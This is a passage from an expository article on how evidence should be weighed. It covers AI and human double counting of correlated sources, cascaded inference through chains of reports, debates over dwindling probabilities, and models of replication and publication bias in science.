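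The measure also cannot correct a pooled estimate, because it does not account for how precise each study is. If reviewers list publications instead of trials, two papers from the same trial will look like two separate studies.

### AI systems that count one source several times

AI systems that summarize research can make the same mistake when one trial produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical claims. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the first piece of evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 which was the independent update, a later analysis of STRIVE or a report from a separate trial called ARISE. It correctly chose ARISE all ten times. But when asked in separate calls to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE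 paper as independent corroboration all five times.

The same thing happened in the study's other two original tests of shared trials. In two further tests, grouping the reports by trial and telling GPT-5.5 to combine evidence at that level reduced the error from four calls out of five to none, and the model still gave weight to the independent trial. Results for four smaller models were mixed. The experiment shows that a model can identify a shared source and still give it too much weight, but five test cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur in practice, and repeated calls about the same papers add little information.

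Exact copies of a report can also make AI models more likely to accept its claims. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models read false reports about invented people and could answer "true", "unsure" or "false". One small model, phi4, accepted 33% of the claims after reading one report and 96% after reading three identical copies. For Gemini Pro, the rate rose from 11% to 59% with three identical copies, and to 100% with three differently worded reports. Telling the models that all the copies were reprints of one wire story made some of them more cautious, but it did not significantly change phi4's answers.

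Some developers now check whether AI search agents count the same evidence more than once. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading prompt for tracing each cited source to its "evidence root", such as a press release or dataset, and failing an answer whose sources all share one root. Such checks depend on accurate information about where each source got its evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing confirms the claim.

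Telling a language model to count each source only once can also make it discard useful evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test in which the correct probability is always known. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models what it was. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the probability they justify starting from even odds.

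| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

The formula for the effective number gives 1.9 and 1.4 for the middle two rows, which is slightly too high for unanimous yes-or-no reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that the same discount is exact for normally distributed errors with equal variances and equal correlations.

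Counting each source once is right only in the last row. When the correlation was zero, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities without any special instruction. When told to count each source once, they did so in all 744 cases, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. Real papers seldom come with a stated correlation, so a model outside the test would have to estimate it. A later analysis of the STRIVE trial, for example, may add new outcomes or a longer follow-up even though it is not a second trial.

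## How evidence weakens as it passes through a chain of reports

Evidence can also lose strength as it passes from one report to the next, even if no one counts it twice. For example, a laboratory measures something, a paper reports the measurement, a review summarizes the paper, and a textbook repeats the review. Someone who relies on the textbook is making a cascaded inference, which means reasoning from a report of the evidence, or a report of a report, instead of from the evidence itself.

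### A yes-or-no message

Suppose that a yes-or-no answer passes through n people in turn. Each repeats what they heard with probability p and otherwise reverses it, independently of the others. Someone who is right 90% of the time behaves just like someone who repeats the message 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, because half of the coin tosses come out right. In general, each reporter repeats the message with probability 2p − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin. If nobody tosses a coin, the last report is right. If anybody does, it is right half the time. This gives

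P(last report is right) = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2.

For p = 0.9, the last report is right with probability 0.66 after five reporters and 0.55 after ten. The probability that all ten reporters pass the report on correctly is lower, at 0.35, because the last report is also right when an even number of reporters reverse it.

Errors seldom cancel when there are many possible messages. If there are ten possible answers and each mistake is equally likely to produce any of the other nine, the last of ten reporters is right with probability 0.38. In *Justification and the Growth of Error*, Roush (2013) discusses the children's game of Telephone, in which players whisper a sentence along a line. A misheard sentence may sound like the original but rarely means anything similar, so later players have little chance of recovering the meaning.

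A failed link does less harm if people can see that it failed. Suppose that each reporter passes the yes-or-no message on correctly 90% of the time and otherwise admits forgetting it. After ten reporters, the message arrives only 35% of the time, but whoever receives it can be certain it is correct. Someone who guesses whenever no message arrives will be right 67% of the time overall, compared with 55% in the chain with hidden reversals. Similarly, a careful reader can discover that a cited paper doesn't exist, but a misquoted number looks like any other.

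### How strong one imperfect report can be

In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin describe a witness who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. The court must judge whether the defendant was really there, and then how strongly being there is evidence of guilt.

Let h be the witness's hit rate, the probability of this testimony if the defendant was there, and let f be the false-alarm rate, its probability if the defendant was not. Let a be the probability that the defendant was there if guilty, and b the probability if innocent. The testimony can come about in two ways, because the defendant was there and the witness said so or because the defendant was elsewhere and the witness was wrong. Its probability if the defendant is guilty is therefore ha + f(1 − a), and the same expression with b applies if the defendant is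 innocent. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the testimony:

(f + (h − f)a) / (f + (h − f)b).

Suppose that the culprit must have been at the scene, so a = 1, and that an innocent person had a 1% chance of being there. Certain knowledge that the defendant was there would have a likelihood ratio of 100. If the witness has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the testimony has a ratio of only 0.9/0.108, or about 8.3. If an innocent person had only one chance in 10,000 of being there, the ratio for certain knowledge would rise to 10,000, but the ratio for the testimony would rise only to about 9.

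The testimony's ratio can never exceed h/f, which is 9 here. It reaches that limit when a is 1 and b is 0, so that being at the scene would prove guilt. The ratio also cannot exceed a/b, the strength of the underlying evidence. Schum and Martin say that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is.

A low false-alarm rate can matter more than a high hit rate. If a witness misses half of what happens but gives a false report only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio of their report has a ceiling of 50. For a witness who misses only 1% but gives a false report 10% of the time, the ceiling is 9.9. A cautious laboratory that often fails to detect real effects can therefore be a better source of positive findings than a sensitive one that reports too many false positives.

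More witnesses can raise the ceiling set by h/f, but not the one set by a/b. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived formulas for several unreliable sources that confirm or contradict each other. In the example with an underlying ratio of 100, testimony from one witness has a ratio of 8.3. With two witnesses who err independently, the ratio rises to 45, and with three it rises to 88. Further witnesses can only make the court surer that the defendant was at the scene, so the ratio never passes 100.

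### No later step can restore what an earlier one lost

The general form of these limits is a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing tells you about another. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. If Y reveals the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit. The inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

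I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

A report based only on a measurement cannot carry more information about the truth than the measurement did. If each reporter in a chain is right 90% of the time, a 1-bit message retains 0.53 bits of information after one reporter, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. If each reporter instead forgets the message 10% of the time and admits it, an average of 0.35 bits remains after ten.

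The inequality doesn't require every summary to lose information. If a coin is tossed 100 times independently, the number of heads is as useful as the full sequence for estimating how often the coin lands heads. But someone who wants to know whether the tosses were independent needs the sequence, so whether a summary is complete depends on the question. Similarly, a review that gives only an average effect may be enough for a doctor but useless to a reader who suspects that one of the studies is faulty.

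The ceilings no longer apply if Z depends on X other than through Y. For example, a reviewer who reanalyses the raw data has evidence about the truth that did not come through the published summary. A witness's behaviour can also provide evidence beyond the content of the testimony. Schum and Martin point out that "I don't remember", from someone who plainly does remember, can be stronger evidence than certain knowledge of the event in question.

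### How people judge second-hand evidence

Psychologists began testing people on such problems in the 1960s and 1970s. Earlier experiments had mostly used direct evidence, such as poker chips drawn from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, review this work and report that people usually changed their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. When the evidence came from unreliable reports, people changed their beliefs too much.

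Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two experiments by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts that made evidence unreliable by flashing it briefly on a screen. People drew conclusions that were too strong, especially when the evidence would have been most telling if seen clearly. Johnson then gave 22 US soldiers problems about two urns of red and blue balls. An agent reported what someone had drawn from one of the urns, and the soldiers knew how often the agent told the truth. The soldiers had to say which urn was more likely to have been used and give the odds.

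They chose the wrong urn in only one of 1,320 problems, but many of the odds they gave were far from correct. Of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. The table shows the odds this rule gives for one reported ball when one urn is 95% red and the other is 5% red.

| Agent's reliability | Correct odds | Odds from the multiplying rule | Ceiling h/f |
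|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 19 | none |
| 90% | 6.1 | 17.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 15.2 | 4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |

The rule ignores what a false report implies. If the agent falsely reports a red ball, the ball was blue, which is strong evidence for the other urn. The soldiers' answers were less extreme than the rule would give, because the soldiers also underrated strong evidence from a perfectly reliable agent. The two errors partly cancelled at high reliability, but at 60% reliability the soldiers' odds were generally too high. Multiplying each soldier's own odds for a perfectly reliable agent by the stated reliability predicted the answers much better than the correct formula did, with an average correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.31. Snapper and Fryback had found signs of the same rule in 1971.

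Steiger and Gettys had proposed a different shortcut in 1972, the "best guess" strategy, in which people choose the most likely intermediate conclusion and largely ignore the alternatives. For example, someone who decides that a defendant was probably at the scene then reasons as if this were certain. Like the multiplying rule, this strategy makes people too confident.

Adding stages makes the overconfidence worse. In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974), 18 enlisted men tried to identify an army division as air, armoured or mechanized. They received information about the division itself, one of its battalions, or a company within a battalion, along with the probabilities connecting each level to the next. The further the information was from the division, the more extreme their estimates were compared with the correct ones.

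Some of this overrating may have little to do with chains. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in experiments, sports betting and financial markets. An unreliable report is a weak signal, so people might overrate it for that reason alone. But the soldiers' descriptions of their method suggest that they also misunderstood how reliability works.

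People seem to weigh testimony better when they break the problem into parts. Schum and Martin found that people who weighed a large body of testimony all at once sometimes treated contradictory testimony as supporting, or overvalued testimony that repeated what they already knew. These errors disappeared when the same people judged the individual links.

### Do long chains leave anything to believe?

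Some philosophers and mathematicians have concluded that long chains leave almost no confidence. In 1699 the Scottish mathematician John Craig argued that each witness in a chain adds a fixed amount of suspicion, and that time adds more. He calculated that the written history of Jesus would lose all credibility by the year 3150. His measure of probability differs from the modern one, and his result reaches zero because he subtracted for each witness. The modern rule instead multiplies, and repeated multiplication by a fixed fraction never reaches zero.

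Pierre-Simon Laplace, in an essay on probability published in 1814, multiplied the probabilities that each witness in a chain was right. If 20 witnesses pass on a story and each is right with probability 0.9, he gave the story a probability below one in eight, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. This is the probability that every witness was right. It is close to the probability that the story is true only if the witnesses could have told many other stories and this one was unlikely to begin with. For a yes-or-no question, the last of the 20 reports still has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so it should raise a reader's belief in the claim very slightly, not lower it.

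David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) contains a more radical argument, about doubts a person has about their own reasoning:

1. Everyone makes mistakes, even in mathematics, so a conclusion is only as probable as one's past record of reasoning makes it.
2. The judgement about that record could also be mistaken, which adds a new doubt.
3. The judgement about the new doubt could be mistaken too, and so on without end.
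4. Each doubt lowers the probability of the original conclusion, and nothing finite can survive endless reductions.

Hume concluded that reason alone would destroy all belief, and that people keep their beliefs only because human nature prevents them from following the argument to its end.

The last step is mathematically wrong. If the successive doubts are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, they add up to 10%, so even infinitely many of them leave a probability of at least 90%. Endless doubts of equal size would reduce the probability to zero, but Hume gives no good reason why a doubt about a small doubt should be as large as the original.

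A new doubt also need not lower the probability, because an estimate of reliability can be too low as well as too high. Roush considers a car owner who thinks a mechanic is right 90% of the time and is 80% sure of that figure. The mechanic says that the car needs a new battery. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.72, but this leaves out the cases where the owner has misjudged the mechanic and the diagnosis is still right. If the mechanic is no better than a coin toss when misjudged, the diagnosis is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. If the mechanic's reliability in those cases is between 85% and 95%, the probability is between 0.89 and 0.91, close to the original 0.9.

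In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga applied the multiplication rule to the historical case for Christianity. In outline, the case requires that God exists, that God would want to reveal something to humanity, that Jesus taught certain doctrines, that Jesus rose from the dead, and that God thereby endorsed the teaching. If each of these five claims has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.59. If each has a probability of 0.8, it is 0.33. Plantinga called this the principle of dwindling probabilities and concluded that historical argument alone could not support firm belief.

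The philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied that Plantinga had fixed the probabilities of the early claims before counting the evidence for the later ones. Good evidence for a later claim can raise the probability of an earlier one. Suppose a theory has a probability of 50%, and an event is 80% likely if the theory is true and 5% likely if it is false. The probability that the theory is true and the event happened is then 40%. If someone establishes that the event happened, the probability of the theory rises to 94%, and so does the probability that both hold. The joint probability dwindles only while the later claims have no evidence of their own. This reply corrects the structure of Plantinga's calculation, but it does not settle how strong the historical evidence is.

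A 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver shows a related mistake. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would give 25%. The most likely explanation is that a candidate who survives the early stages has strengths that also help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been higher. A comment in the online discussion *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* objects that the name doesn't make clear whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages or estimating the stages badly. Dividing an event into stages is sound if each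 estimate takes the earlier successes into account.

### When extra steps do not add error

Roush's larger argument builds on the fact that a claim can be true even if the one before it is false. Suppose that each claim in an argument is true with probability a if the claim before it is true, and with probability x if the claim before it is false. As the argument grows longer, the probability of the latest claim approaches

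x / (1 − a + x).

If a false claim can never lead to a true one, x is 0 and the limit is zero, as in the series model. For yes-or-no reporters, x equals 1 − a and the limit is one half. With a = 0.95 and x = 0.5, the limit is 0.91. Roush concludes that reliability can hold steady over many steps if every line of an argument is roughly half plausible on its own.

The conclusion then stays probable, but the argument adds very little to its probability. Suppose each claim has probability a = 0.95 if the previous claim is true and x = 0.5 if it is false. The truth of the first premise then raises the probability of the next claim by 45 percentage points, but that of a claim ten steps later by only 0.03 points. Nearly all the confidence in that later claim comes from the background plausibility of the claims near the end of the chain. The data processing inequality still holds, so the conclusion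 of a long argument of this kind cannot carry much information about its starting point.

In some chains, x is close to zero. Roush describes a valuable painting that passes through 15 pairs of hands on its way to an auction, with a 99% chance at each transfer that it remains the genuine work. The chance that the genuine painting arrives is about 86%, because a forgery does not turn back into an original. The buyer hires an expert to examine the painting itself, which adds a step but tests the result without relying on the 15 transfers.

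Filling gaps in a proof can make it both longer and safer. If five small steps, each with a 1% chance of error, replace a single leap with a 10% chance, the risk in that part of the proof falls to about 5%. Roush notes that this can backfire if the tedium of small steps makes a reader careless.

### Confidence that flows back from consequences

Mathematicians are often nearly certain of theorems whose proofs have thousands of steps. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) offers an explanation. Viteri and DeDeo built dependency graphs from 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof-checking system similar to Lean, and from four human-written texts, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In their model, a reader's belief flows forwards from premises to consequences and also backwards, so a believable consequence makes its premises more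 believable.

Each claim in the model is either believed or disbelieved, and each link pulls the claims at its two ends towards agreement. When links are equally strong in both directions, the probability of a whole pattern of belief is proportional to

exp(β × (links that agree − links that disagree)),

where β is the strength of a link. A single link between two claims then disagrees with probability 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is the error rate of one step. The reader begins with a mild inclination to believe each claim, set at 75% in the main examples, and a simulation then revises the claims repeatedly in the light of their neighbours.

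When the error rate falls below a threshold, roughly 10% in the examples, belief jumps from doubt to near certainty across the whole proof. With 1% error per step, average belief in the final theorem exceeded 99% for most of the Coq proofs. The network for the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, contains 12,407 claims. If the theorem depended on every claim and each had a 1% chance of error, the series model would put the theorem's probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

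The jump happens because influence weakens along each path through the network while the number of paths grows. It cannot occur in a simple chain, which has only one path between any two claims. The Coq networks have a great many paths because hundreds of claims use the same few basic ones. Reasoning from premises and reasoning from consequences also have to be fairly balanced. If a reader relies much more on consequences, belief in the theorem can fall, because doubts about the conclusion spread downwards and good axioms can no longer overcome them.

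Viteri and DeDeo say that the model describes how people come to believe proofs and doesn't show that they should. Disbelief can spread through the same links just as quickly, and readers end up believing because they start out inclined to. The source of that inclination therefore matters a lot. If ten claims stand or fall together and each has separate evidence at odds of 3 to 1, the combined odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten seem plausible only because the reader trusts the author, the odds are still 3 to 1. The model doesn't distinguish these cases, which differ far more when there are thousands of claims.

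A consequence of a set of axioms can be evidence for them if it has support of its own. If the axioms are 90% likely to be right, and they imply a fact that would have only a 30% chance of holding if they were wrong, then confirming that fact raises their probability to 97%. This works when everyone can check the fact directly. If the only reason to believe a consequence is that it follows from the axioms, treating it as support for them counts the same evidence twice.

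The model's confidence in a proof also depends on how the author writes it up. Wiles's proof reached only 94% at the 1% error rate, which Viteri and DeDeo attribute partly to Wiles not mentioning common lemmas every time he uses them. Mentioning each use would create more paths and raise the model's confidence in the proof without changing the mathematics.

All 48 Coq proofs had passed a computer check, so they cannot show whether faulty proofs would produce the same surge of belief. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that fatal errors might leave a different pattern in the network, but testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs. In at least one case, mathematicians trusted a faulty proof for years. They accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal gap in it. The theorem itself was true, as a computer-assisted proof showed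 in 1976.

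## What replication and follow-up studies show about a finding

As Kempe's proof shows, an accepted result can be unsound. In the experimental sciences, some later studies of a finding are much better evidence for it than others. To weigh them, we first need the probability that a finding is true when a single study supports it.

### One positive study

A study's p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Researchers usually report a positive finding when the p-value is below 0.05. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculated how often such findings are true from the prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true, the power w (the probability that a study detects a real effect), and the false-positive rate f.

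Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so a positive finding is true with probability 80/125, or 0.64. If O is the prior odds, the general formula is

P(true | positive) = wO / (wO + f).

This is the standard calculation, which multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, here w/f = 16. The result depends heavily on the prior. A positive finding is true 14% of the time if the prior is 1% instead of 10%, and 94% of the time if the prior is 50%.

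If ten teams test the same false hypothesis, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result. For someone who hears only that at least one of the ten succeeded, the probability that the finding is true is therefore 0.22, compared with 0.64 after a single team's positive result. Ioannidis illustrates this with a search through 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a single team's positive finding is true about 12 times in 10,000. Ioannidis's paper gives 1.5 in 10,000 for ten teams, but its own formula gives 2.5.

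### Successful and failed replications

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended the calculation to several studies. Suppose a second team independently repeats each of the 125 positive studies with the same power and false-positive rate. The team would replicate 64 of the 80 true findings and about 2 of the 45 false ones, so a replicated finding would have a 0.97 probability of being true.

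If the replication fails, the probability that the hypothesis is true drops to 27%. This is still above the 10% it had before any testing, because a study with 80% power misses one real effect in five. A second failure lowers the probability to 7%.

Counting the positive studies while ignoring the negative ones can badly mislead. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculate that if at least three of ten studies are positive, the finding is true with probability 0.90, given prior odds of 1 to 10 and 80% power. That figure averages over all results from three positive studies to ten. If exactly three are positive, the probability is below 1%, because a real effect would normally have produced about eight. With 20% power, a real effect would produce roughly three, and the probability given exactly three is 66%.

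Bias changes these numbers. Ioannidis measures it as u, the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for example after trying several ways of excluding patients. The table uses the same 10% prior, 80% power and 5% false-positive rate as before.

| Bias u | Original study alone | After a successful replication | After a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
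| None | 64% | 97% | 27% |
| 10%, original only | 39% | 91% | 12% |
| 10%, both studies | 39% | 78% | 12% |
| 30%, both studies | 22% | 42% | 6% |

Bias in the replication weakens the evidence from a success but not from a failure. In this model, bias turns the same share of negative results into positive ones whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for a negative result does not change. The table also assumes that the two studies' biases are independent. If one flaw affects every study, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s, as described earlier.

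### Is the calculation fair?

Ioannidis wrote that "it can be proven that most claimed research findings are false." Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. They objected that the model assumes that evidence is weak, so even a meta-analysis can never provide strong evidence.

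Because of the bias term, the probability that a positive finding is true cannot exceed O/(O + u), however large the study, where O is the prior odds and u is the bias. With a 10% prior and 10% bias, this ceiling is 53%. Ioannidis presented it as a useful feature of the model in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply* (2007). Whether the ceiling is realistic depends on the kind of bias. Leaving out a few patients can easily move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 but will rarely produce one of 0.0001, so if this is the only problem, the ceiling is too low for very strong results. The ceiling is more plausible when the design or the instruments are faulty, because such a fault can produce a tiny p-value as easily as a borderline one.

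Another dispute was about how to treat p-values. The 64% figure is an average over strong and weak results. For a study designed to have 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, so the probability that the finding is true is 21%. If the p-value is below 0.001, the probability is 97%, as high as after a successful replication. Ioannidis replied that the formula works with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

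The priors are harder to defend because nobody had measured them. Ioannidis assumed that half of the treatments tested in large, well-run trials work, and calculated that 85% of the trials' positive findings would be true. For well-powered exploratory studies in epidemiology, he assumed prior odds of 1 to 10 and more bias, which lowered the figure to about 20%. The formula is correct, but the title's claim that most published findings are false depends on these guesses and on how much research of each kind people publish.

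Critics also object to dividing hypotheses into true and false, since many effects are probably small rather than exactly zero. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses this by modeling effects of any size. If the 900 "false" hypotheses in the example actually have tiny effects, half in each direction, then about half of the 45 spurious findings have the right direction by luck. In that case, 82% of positive findings have the right direction, although only 64% describe an effect of useful size. The literature is therefore more reliable about the direction of effects than about their size.

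### Three kinds of later study

Some later studies replicate a finding directly, and others test the same claim by different means. The largest group is usually studies that build on the claim without testing it, and these are the easiest to mistake for confirmation.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, give an example of follow-up studies that test parts of a claim. Biologists first found in fruit fly cells that an enzyme called Dicer starts RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes. Other laboratories then tested parts of this claim in yeast, plants, worms, mice and humans, using various methods. Such tests can expose a flaw in the original method that a direct replication would repeat.

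A failed follow-up test is hard to interpret because the new prediction may not follow from the claim. Suppose the prediction follows with probability 0.7. If the claim is true, the test succeeds 80% of the time when the prediction follows and 5% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall probability of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575.

Suppose a study that merely builds on the finding has a 0.8 probability of success if the finding is true and 0.6 if it is false. For example, a school might design a memory course around a psychological finding, and the course might work even if the finding is false, because the pupils practise more. The table starts from the 64% probability that the finding is true after one positive study.

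| Later study | Success multiplies odds by | Failure multiplies odds by | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replication | 16 | 0.21 | 97% | 27% |
| Test by other means | 11.5 | 0.45 | 95% | 44% |
| Study that builds on it | 1.33 | 0.50 | 70% | 47% |

Even if they are independent, ten successful studies of the last kind have a combined ratio of only 1.33¹⁰, or about 18, which is roughly the ratio for one successful direct replication. Ten successes in a row are also unusual. If the finding is true, we should expect eight successes and two failures, which have a combined ratio of just 2.5. Averaged over successes and failures, one direct replication changes the log odds as much as about 21 such studies if the finding is true, and as much as about 13 if it is false.

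Unpublished failures weaken the evidence further. If researchers publish every success but only a tenth of their failures, ten published successes in a row multiply the odds that the finding is true by only about 1.5. A large literature can therefore build on a finding and leave the probability that it is true almost unchanged.

These figures depend on the assumed 0.6. When a later study would almost certainly fail if the finding were false, its success can be as informative as a direct replication. For example, engineers might build a device that works only if a predicted effect exists. How strongly a follow-up study's success supports a finding therefore depends on how likely that success would be if the finding were false.

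Psychologists disagree about how well follow-up work filters out errors. *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* presents a debate between Richard Shiffrin and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. Shiffrin argued that scientists ignore most unlikely results and follow up the few important ones, which advances science whatever the outcome. Wagenmakers feared that false findings could become so common that nobody could tell which results deserve follow-up. His example was behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues unconsciously change what people do minutes or even months later. In his view, that entire literature has proved spurious, even though it contained many studies that seemed to support one another.

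### How publication bias turns false claims into facts

Nissen and colleagues model how a community comes to accept a claim. Researchers test it repeatedly, with power w and false-positive rate f. They publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their odds after each publication as if every result had been published. Testing stops when belief in the claim rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, or falls below a matching lower one. Nissen and colleagues call acceptance at the upper threshold canonization.

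True claims almost always reach the upper threshold in this model, but false claims can reach it too. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 tests of a false claim give 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. Readers multiply their odds by 16 for each positive result and divide them by 4.75 for each negative one, so canceling one positive takes about 1.8 negatives. Canceling all 50 takes about 89 published negatives, or 9% of the 950. If researchers publish fewer than that, belief in the false claim tends to rise as the literature grows.

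Some false claims become accepted by chance even when researchers publish more than 9% of negative results. In simulations with these error rates and even starting odds, Nissen and colleagues found that many false claims became accepted when researchers published less than 20% of negative results under strict thresholds for acceptance, or less than 30% under lax ones. The starting belief usually made little difference.

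One study examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 3 of the 24 negative ones as negative, so a negative trial was about 13% as likely to appear as a positive one. That is slightly above the break-even rate of 9%, but it would be below the break-even rate of 15% that applies if the false-positive rate is 10%. Researchers also published five negative trials as if they were positive, which has the same effect as Ioannidis's bias term u.

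Demanding more evidence may not stop false claims from being accepted. When belief in a false claim rises on average, a higher threshold for acceptance gives it more time to rise. With a false-positive rate of 25%, raising the threshold made false acceptance more common if researchers published less than about 30% of their negative results. Hidden flexibility in the analysis makes the problem worse. If readers think the false-positive rate is 5% when it is really 25%, researchers must publish about 59% of negative results to stop belief in a false claim from rising on average.

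Surprising negative results may be easier to publish, which would help prevent false claims from being accepted. Evolutionary biologists once proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative results appeared in growing numbers later, probably because they had become interesting. When Nissen and colleagues let the probability of publishing a negative result rise with belief in the claim, false claims were accepted much less often in their model.

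The model leaves out some other protections against error. Real researchers can lose interest in a claim before deciding whether it is true, and a false claim that they accept may eventually conflict with other results. But if most studies that depend on the claim have a 60% chance of success even when it is false, such conflicts may take a long time to notice.

### Which results are worth publishing?

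McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, model a whole population of hypotheses instead of a single claim. At each step, a researcher does the following:

1. With probability r, the researcher repeats a test of a randomly chosen published hypothesis. Otherwise they test a new one, which is true with probability b.
2. The test comes out positive with probability w if the hypothesis is true and f if it is false.
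3. The researcher publishes any new positive finding. New negative findings, successful replications and failed replications each have their own probability of publication.

McElreath and Smaldino give each hypothesis a tally, its published positive results minus its published negative ones, and calculate what share of the hypotheses at each tally are true. In their optimistic setting, with b = 0.1, 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, most hypotheses with a tally of 2 are true. In their pessimistic setting, with b = 0.001, 60% power, a 10% false-positive rate and strong publication bias, a hypothesis is probably true only if its tally is 5 or more.

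Replicating more often has little effect on what a given tally means, but it lets more hypotheses reach a high tally. The main threats to reliability are a low b and a high f, which make both original findings and replications less reliable. Better theories can help as much as better experiments because they raise the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

Publishing failed replications makes the literature more reliable, but publishing every new negative finding has almost no benefit in this model and can do harm. Most new hypotheses are false anyway, and researchers who choose what to replicate at random waste much of their effort on hypotheses that have already failed once.

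McElreath and Smaldino conclude that, across the whole pool of findings, publishing a failed replication is usually more informative than publishing a successful one. When most new positive findings are false and 95% of the false ones fail a replication, publishing the failures removes many false findings from the positive tallies. The conclusion would not hold for a single finding in the earlier example, where a success multiplies the odds by 16 and a failure only divides them by 4.75.

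Nissen and colleagues object that a tally of positive minus negative results discards too much information. If studies have 30% power and a 1% false-positive rate, a single negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, while three positives and four negatives have a combined ratio of about 6,700 in favour of the claim. Both records have a tally of −1. Hiding some negative results may therefore help someone who sees only the tally, but someone who sees the full record has no reason to want this. McElreath and Smaldino describe the tally as a tactical simplification, so their case against publishing all new negative findings is strongest where it rests on the limited time of readers and replicators. Both models support publishing failed replications.

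### What large replication projects have found

Several large projects have measured how often published results hold up, but they measure different things. SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers, examined papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of test. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and analysis, robustness means getting a similar result from the same data with another reasonable analysis, and replicability means getting a similar result from new data. Reproducibility and robustness tests are step checks, and replicability tests are result tests.

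In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report SCORE's replications of 274 positive claims. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) describe attempts to recompute the results of 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* covers 25 replications judged on both statistical significance and effect size.

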